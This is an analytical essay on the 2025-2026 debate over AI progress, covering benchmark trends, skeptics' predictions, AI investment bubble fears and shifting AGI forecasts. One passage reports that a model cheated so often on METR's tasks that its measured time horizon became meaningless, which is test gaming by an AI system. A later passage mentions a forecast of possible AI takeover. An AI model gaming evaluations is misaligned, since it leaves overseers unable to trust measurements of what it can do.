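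The complaint that test scores overstate usefulness still stands, and METR itself had evidence for it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools sped them up. METR also ran an agent on a few of the same tasks, and the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. The trial shows that a horizon of an hour or two on tidy, self-contained tasks did not translate directly into an hour or two of saved work. It used tools from early 2025, so it does not show whether newer models were more useful than older ones.

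### How officials used the letdown

Two White House advisers went further than Marcus. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted on X that weekend that the "doomer" story of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He wrote that the leading models were bunched together and kept overtaking each other, rather than one company's model improving itself and leaving the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy with Sacks, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had now been effectively disproved.

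Sacks had a fair point about competition, since a company with a runaway lead would not keep being overtaken by its rivals. But *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in March 2027, so a disappointing release in August 2025 could hardly refute it. Both men also favored light regulation and wide sales of American AI technology abroad, policies that are easier to defend if AGI is far away. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was more careful. In a *New York Times* essay of 19 August, he and a coauthor wrote only that it was uncertain how soon AGI would arrive, though even this was a retreat for Schmidt, who had helped persuade Washington that it was close.

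### The plateau claim after 2025

METR's later estimates show no slowdown. Using its revised tasks, it put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period from 2019. Reliability has improved less. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of nearly five hours, but reached 80% only on 27-minute tasks, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By mid-2026 the measure was becoming unreliable. eWeek (2026) reported that METR's standard method gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours, but the model cheated so often that counting those attempts as successes would have raised the figure above 270 hours. METR did not consider either number robust.

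Progress in mathematics is harder to dispute. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, a month before GPT-5. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The following month OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. In November Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and then Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on the same day, that VP and VNP are different. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the latter result means the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size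 of the matrix. Computer scientists had treated this problem as an easier precursor to P versus NP since the late 1970s.

The simple claim that AI had reached a plateau and was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while" was wrong, but Newport's account of the cause may still be right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from post-training, and his argument had allowed for the gains in mathematics. The state of AI agents at the end of 2025 also fit his view well. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* he noted that no other kind of work had an equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and described ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

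Marcus has partly changed his assessment. In September 2026 he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, had found that Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, by writing a compact symbolic model of each one. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this extraordinarily vindicating. His claim is plausible, but OpenAI has not published how Astra works, so it is hard to say whether the model departs from the approach he criticized or is a product of it. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, he suggested that OpenAI's October papers could be a step toward AGI or could reflect a method that works only where a program can check proofs.

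The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less patient with such replies. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) he complained of a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics insist that they never doubted whatever AI has just done and then name a new test. The complaint is only partly fair to Marcus, who had always allowed for uneven progress but who also asked in August 2025 how AI could invent new science when it couldn't even report existing science accurately. AI has since produced new results, at least in mathematics.

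### Marcus's dated predictions

Marcus's predictions are easier to score than most in this debate because he publishes them in lists. In *Review of past predictions*, at the start of 2025, he made 25 predictions for the year, 17 of them with high confidence. At the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 as correct. That is probably about right, but in many of them he predicted only that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak American regulation. Few people had predicted the opposite, so these predictions are less informative than his riskier ones.

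| Prediction | When he made it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 2025 | Start of 2025, high confidence | Right |
| Valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025 | Start of 2025, medium confidence | Wrong; OpenAI's went from over $150 billion to $500 billion |
| Possibly no across-the-board leap worthy of the name GPT-5 in 2025 | Start of 2025, low confidence | Mostly right, though he made general opinion the judge |
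| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2025 | Undecided; OpenAI's Greg Brockman has called GPT-6 Astra AGI, and Marcus disagrees |
| People will remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble | End of 2025 | Wrong on timing; the Nasdaq set a record in October 2026 |

He has done well on the flaws of current models and badly on investors, as he admits.

### The 95% figure

About a week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman told reporters over dinner that investors as a whole were "overexcited" about AI and that some would get "very burnt". He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time and said OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Quartz's *The AI bubble fears are getting worse* noted that Altman was reportedly seeking funding at a $500 billion valuation at the time.

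A few days later Fortune (2025) publicized *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" on $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed over 300 public AI projects.

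Sixty percent of organizations had evaluated a custom or specialized AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one to successful use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Many people took the figure to mean that 95% of AI pilots fail, but that 95% includes the 80% of organizations that had never run one. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organizations piloting them and 40% reporting success.

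The 5% figure is also shaky. If it comes from the 52 organizations in the interviews, it represents two or three of them. Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. They were therefore recording opinions, and a company that had not measured its gains would count as a failure. Elsewhere they wrote that about 67% of tools developed with outside partners and 33% of those built in-house reached deployment, which is hard to reconcile with 5%. They acknowledged that their figures were only "directionally accurate". They also had a stake in their explanation, since they blamed the failures on tools that do not learn or remember and recommended agent frameworks, including NANDA's.

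The same report found that workers at over 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Fortune called this a "shadow AI economy". It suggests that workers found chatbots useful, which weakens the argument that the 95% figure proves AI does not work. It does less to weaken the claim of a bubble, because revenue from workers' $20 subscriptions is small compared with the cost of data centers.

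### August's share falls and the autumn deals

On 19 August the Nasdaq fell 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5% and Palantir 9.4%. Nusca (2025), in *Just don't call it an AI bubble*, suggested the MIT report and Altman's remarks as causes but said the fall might be a small correction. Marcus attributed it mostly to GPT-5, which had been out for twelve days. Nobody can really tell which explanation is right. Stocks rose again that Friday after the chair of the Federal Reserve hinted at lower interest rates.

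The case for a bubble rested on high valuations. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had calculated in July that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued relative to earnings than their counterparts in the 1990s. Marcus compared the $2.7 trillion valuation of nearly 500 private AI companies with his own rough estimate of $25 billion a year in revenue for the sector, a ratio of over 100 to 1. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush, by contrast, thought the AI revolution was still in its early days (Nolan, 2025, *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*). Morgan Stanley expected AI to save S&P 500 companies $920 billion a year. Quartz pointed out that the banks were also financing the data centers, which is a reason to trust their optimism somewhat less. The better reply was that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could pay for much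 of their construction out of existing profits, which most dot-com companies never had.

In the autumn the argument moved to how AI companies were paying for computing power. In September Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill its data centers with Nvidia's chips. In October AMD, a rival chip maker, offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares for a cent each as OpenAI bought its chips. Critics called such deals circular because a supplier was funding its own customer. The sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than ordinary sales, and if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its orders. Telecom equipment makers lent to their customers in the late 1990s and lost both the loans and the orders when those customers failed. Critics also worried about debt. Oracle, which had a contract with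 OpenAI reportedly worth $300 billion, sold $18 billion of bonds in September, and Meta arranged about $27 billion of mostly borrowed money for a single site in Louisiana.

Altman replied in November that OpenAI would end the year with annualized revenue of over $20 billion and expected hundreds of billions by 2030. He put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its revenue, so OpenAI could meet them only if sales grew enormously or investors kept supplying money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw something very different from a bubble, and reported record quarterly sales of $57 billion. Those sales were evidence of demand for chips in 2025, but didn't establish whether buyers would earn enough from them.

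### The fall in AI shares in 2026

Investors kept supplying the money for another year. Then on 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, and the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Marcus (2026) reported in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that by mid-November Nvidia was down 29% over six months, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. He expected Nvidia's interim chief executive to be less willing than Huang to finance the companies that buy its chips. Lenders were pulling back too. Marcus thought the numbers looked like a bubble popping, but conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

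Critics of circular deals had warned about this dependence on Nvidia's money, and the bubble claim looks considerably stronger than it did in 2025, though it is not settled. On 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, still about 13% above its close on 19 August 2025, so anyone who sold in that first scare had missed a gain even after the fall. The index includes many companies that do not depend on AI.

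The fall is weak evidence about what AI can do. Expected profits can collapse while the technology keeps improving, as in the dot-com crash, because profits also depend on interest rates, chip costs and access to credit. Marcus himself blames the missing profits partly on price wars between companies with similar models. Reuters reported that investors in November 2026 were also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. AI proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that same month.

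## October 2025 to December 2026: Karpathy's ten-year estimate and the movement of forecasts

On 17 October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about ten years away. In August, Marcus had thought AGI would come "maybe in the next decade", but Karpathy's almost identical estimate troubled the AI industry much more. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, had been Tesla's senior director of AI, and used coding agents every day.

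### What Karpathy told Patel

In the interview, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy was reacting to a slogan that 2025 was "the year of agents". He preferred "the decade of agents". He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern that a company would hire. He said nobody would hire Claude or Codex because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them.

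The last problem is the lack of continual learning. A model starts every conversation from the same state. Karpathy suspected that people turn the day's events into lasting knowledge during sleep, and language models have no equivalent step. He thought each user might eventually get a small set of personal weights (the numbers a model learns in training), since a longer context window would not be enough by itself.

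He was also unimpressed by reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the progress in reasoning models. A model tries a math problem hundreds of times, and training reinforces every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt produces only one bit of feedback. He still thought it was better than the pure imitation that came before.

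Karpathy's most useful evidence came from nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that he had just written to show how to build a small ChatGPT. Coding agents had been little help. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight graphics chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They did well only on code that appears often on the internet. Patel pointed out that this mattered for *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research, and Karpathy agreed that it was why his timelines were longer.

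Patel also asked Karpathy why he had said a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy answered that it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me". The answer is frank but gives the number little support. The flaws he listed are good reasons not to expect his kind of agent in 2026, though they do not help much in choosing between five years and fifteen.

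### The march of nines and 2% growth

Karpathy drew his argument for why the last stretch takes so long from self-driving cars, and called it a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and each takes about as much work as the one before. Suppose an agent does 20 tasks each workday. At 90% it averages two errors a day, at 99% one a week, and at 99.9% one every ten weeks. Only the last of these rates would be tolerable in a job where mistakes are expensive.

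Karpathy said his team at Tesla achieved two or three nines of reliability in about five years. At that pace, a decade would add four to six. But the march of nines can also support short timelines. Sinha and colleagues had calculated that each extra nine lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long, and at METR's doubling time of 131 days, a tenfold increase takes only about 14 months. The underlying disagreement is whether agents improve at Tesla's pace or at METR's, which can't be resolved from the metaphor alone. METR's main measure also uses a success rate of only 50%, far below the reliability Karpathy had in mind.

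More surprisingly, Karpathy expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth that has lasted for two and a half centuries. He sees AI as a continuation of computing. Compilers took over writing low-level code, search engines and code editors took over other chores, and each time people moved up to more abstract work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought this position was indefensible. He argued that Karpathy either was not really imagining AGI or was leaving out what it would do. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A compiler makes a programmer more productive, but a company cannot run a million copies of it in place of programmers. AI that could do an intern's job, and later a senior researcher's, would add workers as well as tools, and the trend of the past 250 years includes nothing like that. Slow diffusion might hold growth near 2% for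 some years after AGI, but that would only delay its effect on growth. Mowshowitz also objected to people taking comfort in the ten-year figure, because a decade is not long to prepare for the automation of most work.

### The reaction and the correction

*Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) collected reactions on X four days after the interview. One chief executive wrote that if the interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would. The podcast host John Coogan wrote of "whiplash" and noted that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had called large language models a "dead end" a few weeks earlier.

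Karpathy and Sutton disagreed about what to build. As Karpathy understood him, Sutton wants a single algorithm that learns everything from experience, as an animal seems to. Karpathy replied that a zebra can run minutes after birth because evolution has already built most of what it needs. He considered training on internet text a crude substitute for evolution, and he thought agents had to be built on top of models trained that way. He had tried the alternative at OpenAI with an agent that was meant to learn to operate web pages by mouse and keyboard, but it succeeded too rarely to learn anything. If Sutton is right, companies will have to replace their language models, whereas Karpathy expected a decade of work on improving them.

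Karpathy's estimate was also weak evidence of a bubble. He had given a timeline for AGI, and he had also called the early agents "extremely impressive". Ten years would still be a long wait for an investor who believed Elon Musk, who had predicted AGI for 2025 or 2026, or Dario Amodei, who expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. On 18 October Karpathy posted a correction on X, which FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* quotes. He wrote that his timelines were 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than one would hear at a San Francisco AI house party, but still "quite optimistic" compared with those of a rising tide of deniers and skeptics. He added that ten years ought to count as a very bullish timeline. Mowshowitz calculated that the party guests would then expect AGI in one or two years, whereas the people he followed mostly expected it in four to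 ten.

Part of the argument was about the meaning of "agents". The day before he heard the interview, Simon Willison had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. In Willison (2025), *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained that he meant programs that run tools in a loop, and that good ones for coding were "here already". He agreed that agents able to replace an employee and learn on the job were not coming that year.

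Karpathy's own use of agents changed within weeks. He wrote on X in January 2026 that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete, and that by December agents were doing about 80%. In March he left an agent to experiment on nanochat for about two days, and it found around 20 changes that together cut the training time by about 11%. Five months earlier he had cited the same project to explain why AI would be slow to speed up AI research, so these posts suggest that one of his reasons for a decade had weakened quickly. But tuning a program against a single score is one of the easier kinds of research, and he did not discuss continual learning or give a new date for AGI in the posts.

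### How forecasts moved after April 2025

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has published the fullest record of changing forecasts. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates, from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and its later updates.

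| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

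In April 2025, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*'s research, already expected a superhuman coder to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors expected. Its main reason was that a fast takeoff requires a company to spend most of its resources on AI for its own research, and FutureSearch thought companies would find selling products more attractive. In October 2025 it saw OpenAI's video app and shopping features as slight evidence for this view, and named Anthropic as the one company heavily focused on speeding up its own research.

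Several newspapers made the shift to later dates look bigger than it was by comparing 2027, which had been the authors' single most likely year for AGI, with their new medians. The median in these forecasts falls after the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades later than 2027 but not much sooner. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by two or three years and Lifland's by about four.

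Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland cited the skeptics as a reason for changing his forecast. Kokotajlo had already moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, partly because of the slowdown in pre-training that Newport would make famous six months later. In August he cited better models of timelines and "slightly slower than expected progress in general". He also recommended the reasoning in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). Greenblatt had thought that much bigger training runs might produce a sudden jump, perhaps to eight-hour tasks on METR's test by that summer. Instead, progress had been about 50% faster than its historical rate, without a jump. Lifland moved to 2035 in November because of early results from his group's new model.

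Half or more of the lengthening in these forecasters' timelines came before Karpathy's interview, and the rest has other explanations. Skeptics and forecasters were mostly reacting to the same facts. Still, a year of posts by Marcus and others may have made the forecasters more inclined to see slow progress without their realizing it.

### METR's developer trial

One of those facts was the slowdown METR found in its July 2025 trial. METR recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with a Claude model. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

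Lifland listed this "downlift" as a reason for moving his forecast from 2031 to 2033 that month. Nikola Jurkovic, another *AI 2027* contributor, called a result from the same month one of the most important for his timelines to date. He didn't name the result, but the date suggests that he also meant METR's trial. It helped move his median for AI that could automate over 95% of 2022's remote jobs from about three years away to about four. The trial mattered to the forecasters because their scenario depends on AI making researchers faster.

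METR's original result was out of date in under a year. Its follow-up in February 2026 found instead that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

### The reversal

By then the forecasts had reversed direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would be enough to reach 24. The measurement was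 very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave similar reasons for shortening its timelines. New models had kept to the faster trend, and Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his bar for an automated coder from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year. Progress was still slower than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August their group put it at 70–90%.

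The evidence that changed these forecasts most was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, its computing power, its staffing and its staff surveys. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the assessment's limits. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

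Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone was now making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, as they define it, would arrive before 2028.

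They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending recent trends in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times, the median was February 2027. These methods are not fully independent, because several start from METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times and AI still accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is a speedup of about 1.3 times, which is much less surprising.

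OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. A November report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave figures for agents' performance, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarized. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing the code that runs finished models for users.

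Karpathy might not hire this intern, because it fails at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning, and people at OpenAI still choose what to work on and which results to pursue. But its success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a decade of slow repairs. METR also found rapid improvement in its own tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

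Other people's forecasts moved too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were making updates that public evidence had justified months before. Benjamin Todd (2026) offers some support for this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts' forecasts were also too slow, and company leaders' were slightly too fast.

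### The case against 2027

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not in the power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would naturally give them more experiments to run. If experimental computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

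Tadepalli also distrusted the informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the answer leaves out its contribution. Still, METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to prefer almost any other evidence to people's impressions of their own speed.

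His remaining evidence was that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals' public models in 2026, although its internal AI was supposedly weaker. If AI-assisted research were already decisive, the companies with the best AI should have widened their lead.

People with long timelines can accept all of METR's findings, as Tadepalli pointed out. They usually doubt the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because that may require data from hospitals, factories and courtrooms that research inside an AI company cannot produce. Kapoor and Narayanan give much the same reason for expecting slow change. According to an Ars Technica report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a study from October 2026 found a bottleneck even in software, where coding agents produced more code but not more finished programs because people still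 had to review the code. Some forecasters with short timelines also allow for a long wait. In August 2026 Lifland, whose median for an automated coder was January 2030, gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.
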